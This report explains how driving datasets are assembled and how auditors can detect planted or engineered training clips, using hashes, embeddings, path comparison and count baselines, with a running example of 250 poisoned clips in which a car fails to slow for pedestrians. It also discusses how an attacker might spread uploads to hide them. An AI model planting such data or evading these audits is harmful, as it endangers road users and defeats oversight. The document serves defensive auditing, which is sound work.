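# Auditing Driving Datasets for Planted or Engineered Data

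## How driving datasets are built and what an audit looks for

A driving dataset is a large collection of traffic recordings from which a computer program learns to drive. Earlier self-driving systems relied heavily on hand-written rules, but many current ones learn most of their behaviour from examples. A neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, predicts what the recorded car did next, and training adjusts those numbers until the predictions are close. The network learns whatever patterns the recordings have in common, including bad driving habits.

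An audit of a driving dataset checks it for material that should not be there. The most serious concern is data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. These datasets are too large to check by watching the footage. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to sudden hazards, reports that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model was trained on 80,000 hours of data and its successor on roughly 115,000. A reviewer who watched 2,000 hours a year would need 40 years to get through the smaller dataset, even with only one camera view per drive. Auditors instead count and compare clips, which are short recordings of driving, each with its sensor data, labels, time and place. Ten-second clips are common industry practice according to *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), though other developers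 use shorter or longer ones.

### From the road to the training set

Developers collect clips in a loop that engineers call a data engine or data flywheel. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain that the developer finds cases the model got wrong, sends them back for new labels, retrains the model and puts the new version on the road, where it makes new mistakes. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) offers an open-source version of the whole loop, so the general design is public even if a company keeps its own private.

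A clip begins as sensor data recorded in a vehicle. The vehicle may be operated partly to collect this data, like those covered by Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, which record camera and sensor data for developing driver-assistance features. Developers may also get footage from an outside supplier. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports training on about 6.3 million 2.5-second clips from recordings made in 28 countries and supplied by a company called NATIX. A test driver, the owner of a private car or an employee of the supplier could plant data at this stage. A stranger could also act out a scene in front of passing cameras, but would control only what the camera sees and not how the car responds.

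Repetition also starts here, because cars use the same roads every day. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured it in nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. About 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples, which researchers hold back to check a trained model, lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, from six American cities, the shares were 45% and 42%. Cars waiting at junctions add more near-repeats, because the scene changes little from one moment to the next.

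Software in the vehicle then selects which data to keep. Common scenes far outnumber rare ones in raw driving data, according to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts the triggers for recording into three types: fixed rules on raw signals, recognisable content such as a particular object, and errors, where behaviour differs from what the software predicted. Shadow mode is one way to find errors. In NVIDIA's account of Tesla's process, a network makes predictions while a person or another system controls the car, and engineers build training data from the network's logged mistakes. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the same Tesla loop, with automatic labelling and a return to shadow mode after each retraining.

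A developer can also send its fleet a request for one kind of scene. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes how engineers can train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples, send it to vehicles over the air, and begin to receive pictures of, say, cobblestone roads within minutes. One version of the method limits collection to once every 30 minutes, and each upload can include details such as place, time of day and vehicle model. Tesla may not use the method in practice, since a patent shows only what a company wanted to protect. Such a request can quickly fill a dataset with similar scenes, which may look very much like a burst of planted clips. Anyone able to alter the request could also control which scenes enter the dataset.

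Duplicate files appear during upload and storage when an interrupted transfer restarts and leaves two files, or when a team merges archives that already overlap. Someone with write access to the servers could also insert files that did not come from any car in the developer's records. Software then cuts the drives into clips, which may overlap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes taking 75 frames from each nuScenes scene and cutting 11 windows of 25 frames, each starting five frames after the one before, so neighbouring windows share 20 frames. An auditor who treats these windows as independent recordings will find near-duplicates (clips that match except for small changes such as cropping, compression or a shift in time) throughout the dataset.

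People or other models then label the clips. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier NVIDIA driving model that also writes out reasons for its decisions, reports that around 10% of the data needs to be human-verified and leaves most labels to models such as GPT-5. A different annotator checks each human label, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them. An annotator, a labelling contractor or anyone who tampered with the labelling model could change what a driving model learns from a clip without altering the video.

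A clip can teach a model to drive badly even if its labels are correct. Alpamayo-R1 takes two seconds of a scene as input and predicts the car's path over the next six. For much of its training, the target is the path the recorded car took, so if that car kept its speed, the model learns to do the same. Human annotators have instructions to discard illegal or unsafe driving, but this safeguard covers only the clips that a person reviews. A 20-second recording can also yield several training samples, so a planted clip may count more than once.

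Curation, the choice of which clips to train on, opens a less obvious route. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, sum up current practice in a score for the value of a scene:

V = w_r R + w_u U + w_d D

R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the current model is about it, and D is how far it lies from the data already in the training set. The three w's are weights that the developer sets. The score suits a developer who wants fewer hours of empty motorway, but a planted near-miss with a pedestrian would also tend to rank high, and the developer's own software would pull it into training. Curation also produces innocent duplicates when different searches find the same clip. The driving-challenge entry in *AXE* (2026) used three selection methods over four rounds, and its team removed duplicates across the rounds, leaving 1,400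 unique clips.

Developers then add synthetic scenes. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes a system that makes seven synthetic versions of each real clip, set in the morning, at golden hour, at night, and in sun, rain, snow and fog, with the same road layout and movements. An automatic filter discards about 3% of the output for visual faults. Each real clip therefore ends up in a group of eight with matching motion, minus any discarded versions. Someone who controlled the generator could produce a harmful group just as easily. Staged tests also produce groups of similar clips. For example, a team may pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind the same van twenty times at the same speed.

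A training run can repeat data without adding a file. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that rebalanced the object classes in the training data and won a nuScenes contest. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports both the number of clips extracted and the effective number after repetition by manoeuvre. An auditor needs both counts, because a person who can edit the sampling weights could make 50 clips appear as often in training as 500 would, without changing the number of stored files.

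Finally, the trained model goes back on the road, and its failures shape the next round of collection. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which a program called the Critic flags poor driving, and Waymo generates improved behaviour for those same events as new training data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and communities as another way to find weaknesses. False reports could therefore steer attention toward a type of scene, though they could not by themselves put footage into the dataset. If planted clips cause a model to fail on a certain type of scene, an honest engineer may respond by collecting many more scenes of that type, and auditors then have to find the planted clips among more similar footage.

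### Planted, engineered and unusual data

Much of what the loop produces is engineered data, meaning data whose content or frequency someone chose to shape the trained model. Developers openly use such data, including the staged dummy, the seven weather versions and the rebalanced classes. Planted data is engineered data that someone adds to a dataset without the knowledge of the people responsible for it. The difference may not be visible in the images. For example, twenty takes of the dummy and the van are ordinary engineered data if the test team logged them, but planted data if a contractor secretly added the same files to a delivery.

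Unusual data is neither. Nobody chose it. A sofa falls onto a motorway, or a marathon fills one morning's uploads with runners.

An invented example will serve to make the tests concrete. A developer holds 10 million clips. Of these, 10,000 show pedestrians at dusk among parked vehicles, and someone planted 250 of the 10,000. In each of the 250, a person steps out between parked vans and the car does not slow down. The planted clips are one in 40,000 of the whole dataset and one in 40 of the dusk scenes. (Whether 250 are enough to change how a model drives is a separate question.)

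A spot check will probably fail. A reviewer who watches 1,000 random clips from the full dataset has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a planted one. A reviewer who instead draws 100 clips from the dusk scenes would expect to see two or three, but might well let them pass, thinking that the driver was careless or that the pedestrian waved the car through. Alpamayo-R1's catalogue of scenes has a category for cases where a car rightly does not yield, because it has right of way or because the pedestrian chooses to wait.

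The audit therefore differs from the usual search for odd clips. Reis and colleagues describe anomaly detection as a search for rare or critical events, and one common technique measures how far a clip lies from its nearest neighbour. This works for the sofa clip. It can fail badly on the 250 planted clips, because each has 249 close neighbours, and adding more makes every one look less unusual. If anything reveals them, it is their similarity as a group, since clips from 250 separate streets and drivers should not be so alike.

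### Null models, p-values, false positives and embeddings

An auditor needs a standard of comparison to judge that a pattern should not be in the data. A null model provides one by describing statistically what the dataset would look like if nothing had been planted. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles recorded the 10,000 dusk clips, an average of ten each. Under a very simple null model, each clip was equally likely to come from any vehicle, independently of the others.

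One vehicle has 20 clips. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model is true. For 20 or more clips from one particular vehicle, it is about 0.0034, or one in 290. This does not mean there is a 0.34% chance that the vehicle's clips are free of planted data, because the calculation assumes that nothing was planted.

Among 1,000 vehicles, three or four should reach 20 clips by luck alone, so reaching 20 does not make a vehicle very suspicious. An auditor who flags them all produces false positives, or alarms about innocent data. The null model was also too simple, because a van that works evening shifts in a crowded district will record far more dusk pedestrians than a car that commutes by motorway at noon. Most of the difficulty in auditing driving data lies in building a realistic null model. It has to account for daily routes, fleet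 requests, overlapping cuts and weather versions, or the audit will mostly detect patterns caused by how the developer collects data.

Some comparisons involve measuring how similar two clips are. Raw video is poorly suited to this because a small change of light alters every pixel. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a clip, so that similar clips get similar lists. For example, using three numbers instead of the hundreds common in practice, a dusk street might get (0.90, 0.10, 0.40), the same street a second later (0.88, 0.12, 0.41), and a motorway at noon (0.10, 0.80, 0.20). The straight-line distance between the two street clips is 0.03, while the distance from the first street clip to the motorway clip is 1.08. Developers already use embeddings to choose training clips, and *AXE* does so in one of its selection methods, so an auditor may find them already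 computed.

### What the tests look for

Auditors use statistics to look for clusters, which are groups of clips that are more alike, or closer together in time or place, than one would expect from the rest of the dataset. Four signs can help them find a cluster.

The most direct sign is likeness between clips. Whoever made the 250 clips may have filmed a dozen scenes and produced the rest by cropping, recolouring or shifting the start, in which case the same vans and shadows will recur under different file names. Frequency can be a sign even when no two clips match, because people do step out between vans in real traffic, but perhaps not this often for the number of hours driven in such streets. Timing is another sign. If the clips are dated to 250 evenings in different months but all reached the server in one night, that needs explaining. The last sign is too little variation. Real drivers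 approach parked vans at different speeds and distances, so clips in which the car always passes at nearly the same speed, with the pedestrian always nearly the same distance away, may have come from a script.

A harmless staged safety test would also show several of these signs. A patient attacker could try to suppress them by filming in many places and spreading the uploads over months. That takes work and tends to undermine the attack, because every real variation added to hide the pattern also makes the planted lesson less uniform.

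## Finding repeated and near-identical recordings

Developers already search their data for duplicates to save storage and training time, so similarity between clips is usually the easiest sign for an auditor to check. The main difficulty is the number of comparisons, since ten million clips form about 50 trillion pairs. An auditor therefore starts with methods that find only exact copies, then moves on to looser ones, which also catch disguised copies but raise more false alarms.

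### File hashes and perceptual hashes

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and two different files practically never share one. Software computes one hash per file, sorts the list and looks for repeats, which avoids comparing every pair of files. For 10 million clips the list takes up 320 megabytes, and nearly all the processing time goes to reading the footage once. This method catches duplicates left by interrupted uploads and merged archives, but misses any copy with even one altered byte, such as a new date in the file's header. Hashing the video, the log of the car's movements and the labels separately helps, because a copy with a false date and place in its log will still share its video hash with the original.

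A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so that similar pictures get similar hashes. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou, 2023) describes the usual method. The software shrinks the image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and turns them into a 64-bit hash, with a 1 for each pattern whose value is above their average and a 0 for each of the others. To compare two images, it counts the bits that differ between their hashes.

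The computation took about 4 milliseconds per image on the test machine. At that rate, processing one frame from each of 10 million clips would take 11 hours and produce 80 megabytes of output, and processing ten frames from each would take just under five days. Extra frames help detect copies that start a little later than the original, but they need to be close together because a car at 50 km/h moves seven metres in half a second.

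Adimoolam and colleagues counted two images as a match only if their hashes were identical. In AICrowd, a public dataset of satellite images, they found that nearly 90% of the 280,741 training images had a copy in the same set. They also tested the method on 10,000 images, including 5,000 copies they had made. It missed two copies and raised no false alarms, while a simpler hash missed 218 and raised 664. However, the test included only exact, rotated and flipped copies. The hash alone would not match rotated or flipped copies, so the software also hashed rotated and flipped versions of every image. An auditor of driving data would mainly want to add hashes of mirror images, because mirrored scenes look natural and a pedestrian coming from the left appears to come from the right. The method may still miss a tightly cropped copy, because cropping moves everything in the picture.

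### How many matches come from chance

Allowing a few bits to differ catches more edited copies, but some unrelated clips will then match by luck. A simple null model treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The chance that two hashes differ in at most t bits is the number of ways to change up to t of the 64 bits, divided by the number of possible hashes. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives:

expected false pairs = 5 × 10^13 × [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,t)] / 2^64

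Here C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64. For a tolerance of 3 bits, the sum in brackets is 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,745. Since 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, the answer is about 0.1.

| Bits allowed to differ | Sum in brackets | Expected false pairs among 10 million clips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43,745 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 million | 23 |
| 8 | 5.1 billion | 14,000 |
| 10 | 184 billion | 500,000 |

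Real road images give far more false matches than random bits would, because the sky is usually bright, the road is usually dark, and the horizon sits at about the same height in every picture from a given camera mount. If only 30 of the 64 bits varied freely and the rest were always the same, a tolerance of 3 bits would produce about 210 million false pairs instead of 0.1.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, hashed images from Cirrus, a driving dataset from Silicon Valley. The dataset has seven sequences, each from a different place. They put five in a training set and two in a test set. Among the roughly 8 million pairs of one training and one test image, 47 had hashes that differed by 10 bits or fewer. If the hash bits were random, the expected number would be about 0.08. At the observed rate, 50 trillion pairs would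 produce about 290 million matches, and few of them would be copies.

The coin-toss figures are therefore a lower limit. A better way to choose the tolerance is to hash clips that cannot be copies of each other, such as clips from different cities, and count how many match anyway. Adimoolam and colleagues found that their false matches in one dataset were low-contrast pictures of water or grassland from different places. In driving data, fog, tunnels and unlit roads would probably cause false matches too. Requiring several frames to match in the right order removes many of these, but it helps little with clips recorded from a parked car, because their frames are all alike.

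### Embeddings and approximate search

Comparing embeddings finds looser matches between clips. A clip's nearest neighbours are the clips with the closest embeddings. A network that processed 100 clips a second would take about 28 hours to compute embeddings for 10 million clips, and at 512 numbers per clip, the embeddings would take up about 20 gigabytes.

*VidaForge* (2026), a set of tools for preparing video data, includes examples that show how much more loosely embeddings group clips than a perceptual hash does. The hash grouped four clips from four source videos that all showed the same rainy street, while embeddings grouped six clips of different market scenes. An auditor would be wrong to treat the market clips as copies, but might find that kind of group useful when looking for one planted event filmed in several streets.

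One processor core can compare about a billion pairs of 64-bit hashes a second, so it could compare all 50 trillion pairs from 10 million clips in about 14 hours. Comparing a pair of embeddings takes hundreds of multiplications, but a large graphics processor could still compare every pair among 10 million embeddings. The work grows with the square of the number of embeddings, so using ten frames per clip instead of one would raise the total to 5,000 trillion pairs.

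The software can find every pair of hashes that differ in at most three bits without comparing all pairs. It splits each 64-bit hash into four 16-bit blocks. If two hashes differ in at most three bits, at least one block must be identical in both, because three differences can affect at most three blocks. The software therefore compares only clips that share a block, which for random hashes means about 3 billion pairs.

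Searches among embeddings usually miss a few matches in exchange for speed. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA removed duplicates from the training data for its video-generating models. The developers first used k-means to sort the videos into 10,000 cells. K-means places 10,000 centres among the embeddings, assigns each video to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its videos, and repeats the last two steps. The developers then compared videos only within each cell and removed about 30% of the training data as duplicates.

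Dividing 10 million clips into equal cells of 1,000 clips leaves 5 billion pairs to compare. Assigning clips to centres adds 100 billion comparisons per round, but the total is still a small fraction of the 50 trillion pairs in the full dataset. Real cells are uneven, and a single cell with a million motorway clips would contain 500 billion pairs. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar step in a later pipeline that produced 200 million clips, and presents it as a way to keep removing duplicates as the dataset grows.

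The search misses pairs of near-copies that fall on opposite sides of a cell boundary. Searching the next-nearest cells as well, or repeating the sort with different starting centres, recovers most of these pairs.

The embedding itself may also leave out what matters. *TraVEL* (2026) trained a network for finding driving videos and rewarded it for ranking clips with similar vehicle paths together. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the retrieval score for speeding up and braking by 9.8 points in a smaller model and 7.2 in a larger one. General-purpose embeddings probably record the look of a street better than what the car does there. In the planted clips, the only thing wrong is that the car does not slow down, so an embedding may place them right next to honest clips of similar streets where it did. (A network trained on the suspect data adds another risk, since corrupted labels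 may have distorted its embeddings.)

### Vehicle paths and object layouts

Someone who recolours a video may forget to change the log of the car's movements, so comparing the paths can reveal the copy. Software takes the car's position ten times a second, then shifts and rotates the coordinates so that both clips start at the same point, facing the same way. It then computes the root-mean-square distance, in metres, between the two cars at matching moments. A ten-second clip yields 200 numbers, or about 8 gigabytes for 10 million clips, and the search can use cells as before.

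Comparing paths can produce false matches because a lot of driving follows the same path. Parked cars all match each other, and so do cars travelling at a steady speed on a straight road. The car in the planted clips drives straight on without slowing, so its path is one of the least distinctive in the dataset.

The objects around the car may be more informative. A layout comparison uses the labelled type and position of each pedestrian and vehicle. It matches objects in one clip with those in the other so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then adds a penalty for each unmatched object. Comparing every pair of clips this way is too slow, so software can first give each clip a coarse summary, such as the number of vans and pedestrians in each ten-metre square, and run the full comparison only where the summaries agree. At a few hundred bytes each, the summaries take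 up a few gigabytes in total.

Comparing the layouts of labelled objects can expose a copy whose images have changed completely, such as a synthetic night version of a daytime clip. This method fails if someone has edited the labels, and it can't tell one empty road from another. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object can be labelled twice when camera views overlap. The software should therefore merge duplicate labels before comparing layouts.

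Checking that clips match in both appearance and movement reduces false alarms. *OSCAR* (2026), which prepares video for training robots, first groups clips that look alike in five sampled frames. It then marks a pair as duplicates only if the movements also match, so it keeps clips of different tasks filmed in the same room. An auditor can also look for clips with the same path and layout but different colours, weather or dates, which may well be altered copies of one recording.

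### Joining pairs into groups

The simplest way to group clips is to link matched pairs, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group. This is fast, but it can chain together clips that have nothing in common. In the overlapping nuScenes cuts described earlier, neighbours share most of their frames and the first and sixth share none, but linking puts them all in one group. Clips from other cars can extend the chain to the next street, until a single group covers much of a city and any planted clips in it are hidden among the rest.

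Removing duplicates can go wrong in the same way. *IronViT* (2026), which describes how its developers prepared a large image collection, compares each image with all earlier ones in its cell, including those already marked for removal. If image B resembles A, and C resembles B but not A, both B and C are removed, even though nothing like C may remain. Losing a few such images may do little harm to a training set, but it could remove evidence that an audit needs.

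A stricter rule admits a clip only if it matches a central member of the group, or every member. This stops the chains but splits off heavily edited copies. A reasonable compromise is to use a loose rule to find candidate groups, then apply the strict rule within each large one. Auditors should also save a list of the groups before anyone deletes duplicates, because routine cleaning could remove most of a set of planted copies and the evidence of how many there were.

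### Why near-copies stay visible as the dataset grows

If the dataset grew to a billion clips and the number of planted clips stayed at 250, a random spot check would be 100 times less likely to find one. Searching for neighbours would still work almost as well, provided the 250 were near-copies.

Suppose a ball in embedding space is centered on one planted clip and is just large enough to contain the other 249 near-copies. If each ordinary clip has a probability p of landing inside, a dataset with N ordinary clips will have Np of them there on average. If p is one in a billion, the ball will contain an average of 0.01 ordinary clips when the dataset has 10 million of them, and one when it has a billion. The dataset would need about 249 billion ordinary clips for the ball to contain as many of them as near-copies.

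The distances between clips also change slowly as the dataset grows. The typical gap between an ordinary clip and its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of clips and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. If d is 20, making the dataset a hundred times larger shrinks these gaps by only about 21%. The gaps between planted copies do not change, because they depend on how much someone edited the copies.

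Group size helps separate copies from chance matches. With random hashes and a tolerance of 8 bits, the 14,000 false pairs would involve about 28,000 clips, nearly all of which would match only one other clip. If 250 near-copies all match one another, they form 31,125 pairs. Even if the attacker started from a dozen different scenes, each near-copy would have about 20 close neighbours.

This argument works only when p is small. For clips filmed at a red light, p is not small, and an ordinary clip may already have thousands of neighbours. The argument also does not help detect 250 scenes that someone filmed separately, because those are not near-copies.

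### Repetition in public driving data

None of the studies covered here looked for planted clips. Most published searches of driving data look for leakage, which is overlap between a model's training and test data. The same methods apply to planted clips. Leakage also matters to an audit because planted clips may end up in both sets. If the recorded driver in those clips doesn't slow down, a test that scores a model on how closely it copies the driver will reward the model for not slowing down.

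KITTI, a widely used dataset from Germany, has 7,481 labelled images. Babu and colleagues used the first 5,231 for training and the other 2,250 for testing, then compared the hash of every training image with the hash of every test image. They found 851 pairs with identical hashes and about 27,000 that differed by 10 bits or fewer, whereas random hashes would produce about 0.1 pairs that close. They also looked through the images and confirmed that many were almost identical. One such pair has file numbers 1453 and 5442, so splitting the files by number did not keep similar scenes apart. This leakage is in the researchers' own split of the labelled images, and the result does not show that KITTI's separate official test images have the same problem.

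The peer-reviewed version, *D-LeDe*, tests for leakage without hashes. The researchers copied 10% of the test images into the training set and retrained an object detector. Its accuracy score rose from 0.486 to 0.595 on Cirrus, but only from 0.852 to 0.856 on KITTI. They took the small gain on KITTI as a sign that its test images had already leaked into the training set. The hash counts are better evidence, because a detector that starts at 0.852 has less room to improve whether or not images had leaked.

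Images that look different can still show the same place, as with the overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 described earlier. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, had already found that more than 84% of validation locations in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2 also occurred in training. They argued that this matters more for drawing maps than for detecting objects, because the road stays the same between visits while the traffic changes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* then tested mapping models on new splits that kept training and validation locations separate, and some models lost more than 45 points of average precision (out of 100).

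More recent work shows that driving scores suffer as well. The NAVSIM benchmark gives a model a recorded scene and scores the path it plans out of 100. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split by assigning whole districts to training or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained models on each split and compared them on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had seen in training.

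| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise places, so its 1.5-point loss is a rough estimate of the effect of changing the training data by itself. The other models lost more, and their losses were concentrated in particular places. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within five metres in about the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere, which is within the margin of error. Models trained on the original split could also draw road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road.

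Researchers disagree somewhat about whether memorised places explain good benchmark scores. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera input with memories of earlier drives at the same location. The model still scored about as well on NAVSIM as leading models, but did much worse on two other benchmarks. According to Poh and colleagues, the same researchers also removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, saw no drop on a test with partly re-rendered scenes, and concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain good scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Because the models and test scenes differed, both results may be right. Poh and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over to re-rendered scenes.

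Training on the same place helped DiffusionDrive almost as much as training on the test scene itself. A search for near-identical images would miss most of these shared locations, because the light and traffic differ from one drive to the next. It therefore makes sense to search by place too, sorting clips into squares a few metres wide and checking each square and its neighbours. This takes very little computing for 10 million clips.

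### How much repetition is ordinary

Much of the repetition that these searches find was recorded while the car was stationary. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model, thinned out runs of nearly identical frames, such as those from waiting at a red light, keeping, for example, 10 frames from a run of 100. This alone cut the training set by about 15%. *AdaDeDup* (2025) shows examples of images that a pruning method discarded from Waymo's data, mostly of stopped traffic and quiet residential streets.

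Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, tested how much driving data a model can do without. They started with a million samples from nuPlan, a large public dataset. Their method divides the area around the car into a grid and counts how often the recorded paths pass through each square. It then favours samples that spread the paths more evenly, as measured by their entropy:

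H = −Σ (N_i / N) log(N_i / N)

N_i is the number of path points in square i, and N is the total number of points. H is highest when every square contains the same number of points, so another straight drive adds little to H and an unusual turn adds more.

A model trained on all the data scored 84.2 in simulated driving. After the method removed 40% of the samples, a model trained on the rest scored 84.5, compared with 78.0 after random removal of the same amount. When the method removed 50%, the score fell to 79.1. Most of the removed samples showed the car standing still or driving straight.

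The exact figure of 40% may not be reliable. Removing only 10% of the data gave a score of 82.6, lower than removing 40%, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The researchers had also shrunk the model from 4.1 million adjustable numbers to 300,000, and a larger model might have made use of more data. They call their experiments relatively limited. Still, if close to 40% of an ordinary dataset is redundant, flagging every repeated path would catch millions of genuine clips. Pruning by path also wouldn't reliably remove the planted clips. Their straight, steady paths would count as redundant, but so would the paths in many genuine clips, and the method ignores the pedestrian.

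## Testing whether rare scenarios appear too often

Counting how often a rare scenario appears can reveal planted clips that a search for duplicates misses. If an attacker films a rare event in 250 separate scenes, none of the clips are copies, but the dataset still gains 250 clips of that event. The count helps only if the auditor knows roughly how many such clips ordinary driving would have produced, and estimating that number is usually harder than calculating the statistics.

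### Setting an expected count

The simplest baseline multiplies the distance driven by an average number of clips per kilometre. To allow for differences between routes, an auditor sorts the driving into cells by place, hour and weather, multiplies the distance in each cell by that cell's own rate, and adds up the results. For the dusk scenes in the running example, the sum might look like this:

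| Dusk driving | Distance (km) | Clips per km | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, dry | 30,000 | 0.20 | 6,000 |
| City centre, rain | 5,000 | 0.09 | 450 |
| Residential, dry | 45,000 | 0.06 | 2,700 |
| Residential, rain | 15,000 | 0.04 | 600 |
| Total | 95,000 | | 9,750 |

Suppose one supplier's cars drove 10,000 km, all in dry city centres. They should have produced about 2,000 clips. An auditor who relied on the average for the whole table would expect only about 1,030, see nearly twice that many, and suspect an honest supplier.

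In slow traffic, hours are a better measure of exposure than kilometres, because a car that takes ten minutes to drive down a street records more people crossing than one that takes two. Dusk comes at about four o'clock in a northern December and after nine in June, so the sun's height is more useful than the time of day. Smaller cells make the comparison fairer, but each contains less driving from which to estimate a rate.

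Earlier data from the same fleet is the easiest source of expected rates, but if it already contains planted clips, they will raise the rate and make later ones look normal. Comparing suppliers partly avoids this problem. In the running example, 270 clips show a person stepping out between parked vans while the car does not slow down. Of these, 250 are planted and 20 are genuine. A supplier that did a tenth of the dusk driving should have about 27 of them, but if all the planted clips came in its deliveries, it has about 252. The auditor can see this excess without knowing how often people step out between vans. The same comparison works between vehicles, but it fails if the attacker spread the clips evenly or added them on the server under every supplier's name.

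Outside traffic data, such as many cities' pedestrian counts and police collision records, does not depend on the developer. But a pedestrian counter registers everyone who walks past a point, whether or not they step into the road, and collision records omit nearly all the occasions when nobody got hurt. An auditor can use these figures to judge whether one district should be busier than another, or dusk busier than noon, but can rarely use them to work out how many clips to expect.

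### How recording triggers distort the baseline

All these baselines assume that clips accumulate in proportion to what happens on the road. In a fleet that records on triggers, software also decides which events to keep:

expected clips = hours driven × events per hour × share of events kept

Suppose the fleet drove 4,000 hours on streets with parked vans and encountered one relevant event every two hours, or 2,000 in all. If the software kept 1% of them, the dataset would hold 20 clips. If an engineer then loosened the trigger so that it kept 13.5%, the same driving would produce 270 clips, which would match the count in the running example even though nobody had planted anything.

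Shadow mode makes this kind of excess quite likely, because it triggers a recording when a driver keeps going where the network predicted braking. A dataset built this way will contain more bad driving per kilometre than occurs on the roads.

Comparisons by hour and weather are unreliable if the trigger works differently in poor light. A classifier that mistakes shadows for pedestrians will save extra clips at dusk even if no more people are out. Comparisons between vehicles are also unreliable when cars run different software versions, or when only some of them receive a request for a certain scene. Upload limits make busy districts look quieter than they are. Under the 30-minute limit in Tesla's patent, a delivery van that meets ten pedestrians in half an hour uploads one clip, the same as a commuter who meets one. Outside traffic data describes the street but doesn't show what the software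 kept.

Developers also send cars to particular places. The Information's *How Tesla Used a San Francisco Neighborhood to Improve Its Driverless Technology* reports that Tesla's engineers noticed people using its Full Self-Driving system, which requires a supervising driver, often took back control in San Francisco's Sunset District. The cars tended to hesitate at left turns, so Tesla sent dozens of test drivers there. This account comes from one unnamed former employee. If it is right, and recordings from those cars went into training, the dataset would contain far more left turns from the Sunset District than the district's ordinary traffic would suggest. Dividing the number of left turns by the distance driven would correct for the extra driving, but not for test drivers choosing routes with awkward turns.

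The best remedy is to record a small random sample of driving at all times, regardless of the triggers. Auditors can use the sample to estimate how often events happen, and compare it with the triggered clips to see how much each trigger overrepresents them. Without such a sample, the auditor needs a log of which triggers ran on which cars and when, and should compare only clips that the same trigger saved during the same period. An attacker who could change the triggers might also be able to change the log.

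### Reports of priority routes at Tesla

In July 2024 Business Insider published a report by Grace Kay alleging that Tesla gave special attention to data from certain drivers. Kay's sources were more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of them anonymous. InsideHook's *Tesla's Self-Driving Prioritizes Elon Musk's Favorite Routes* and Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* summarised the report.

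According to Electrek, the employees said that clips from the cars of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, were scrutinized meticulously. Several annotators said they had worked specifically on routes around the premises of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and around a mansion that Musk used to own. Three current and former workers described a system that prioritized drivers likely to share their experience online. Staff called them "VIP" users and sometimes put their data in separate queues.

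Nearly all of this comes from unnamed staff, including the claim that Musk's car drove better as a result. Nobody measured the effect by comparing those routes with similar ones elsewhere. Some employees gave a reasonable motive for the practice, saying that people who make videos push the system to its limits and so expose useful faults, but another said it felt dishonest.

If the reports are accurate, the clips were engineered rather than planted data, because the people running the labelling work chose the emphasis. A count would still show an excess of clips from a few cars and addresses. That excess might appear only among labelled clips, since the allegations mainly concern what annotators worked on, so it helps to count raw recordings and labelled clips separately. A street with an ordinary share of the recordings but an unusually large share of the labels suggests that someone prioritized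 it for labelling.

### Broad groups and exact subgroups

An auditor with a sound baseline can test the counts against a null model, usually the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a fixed average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count.

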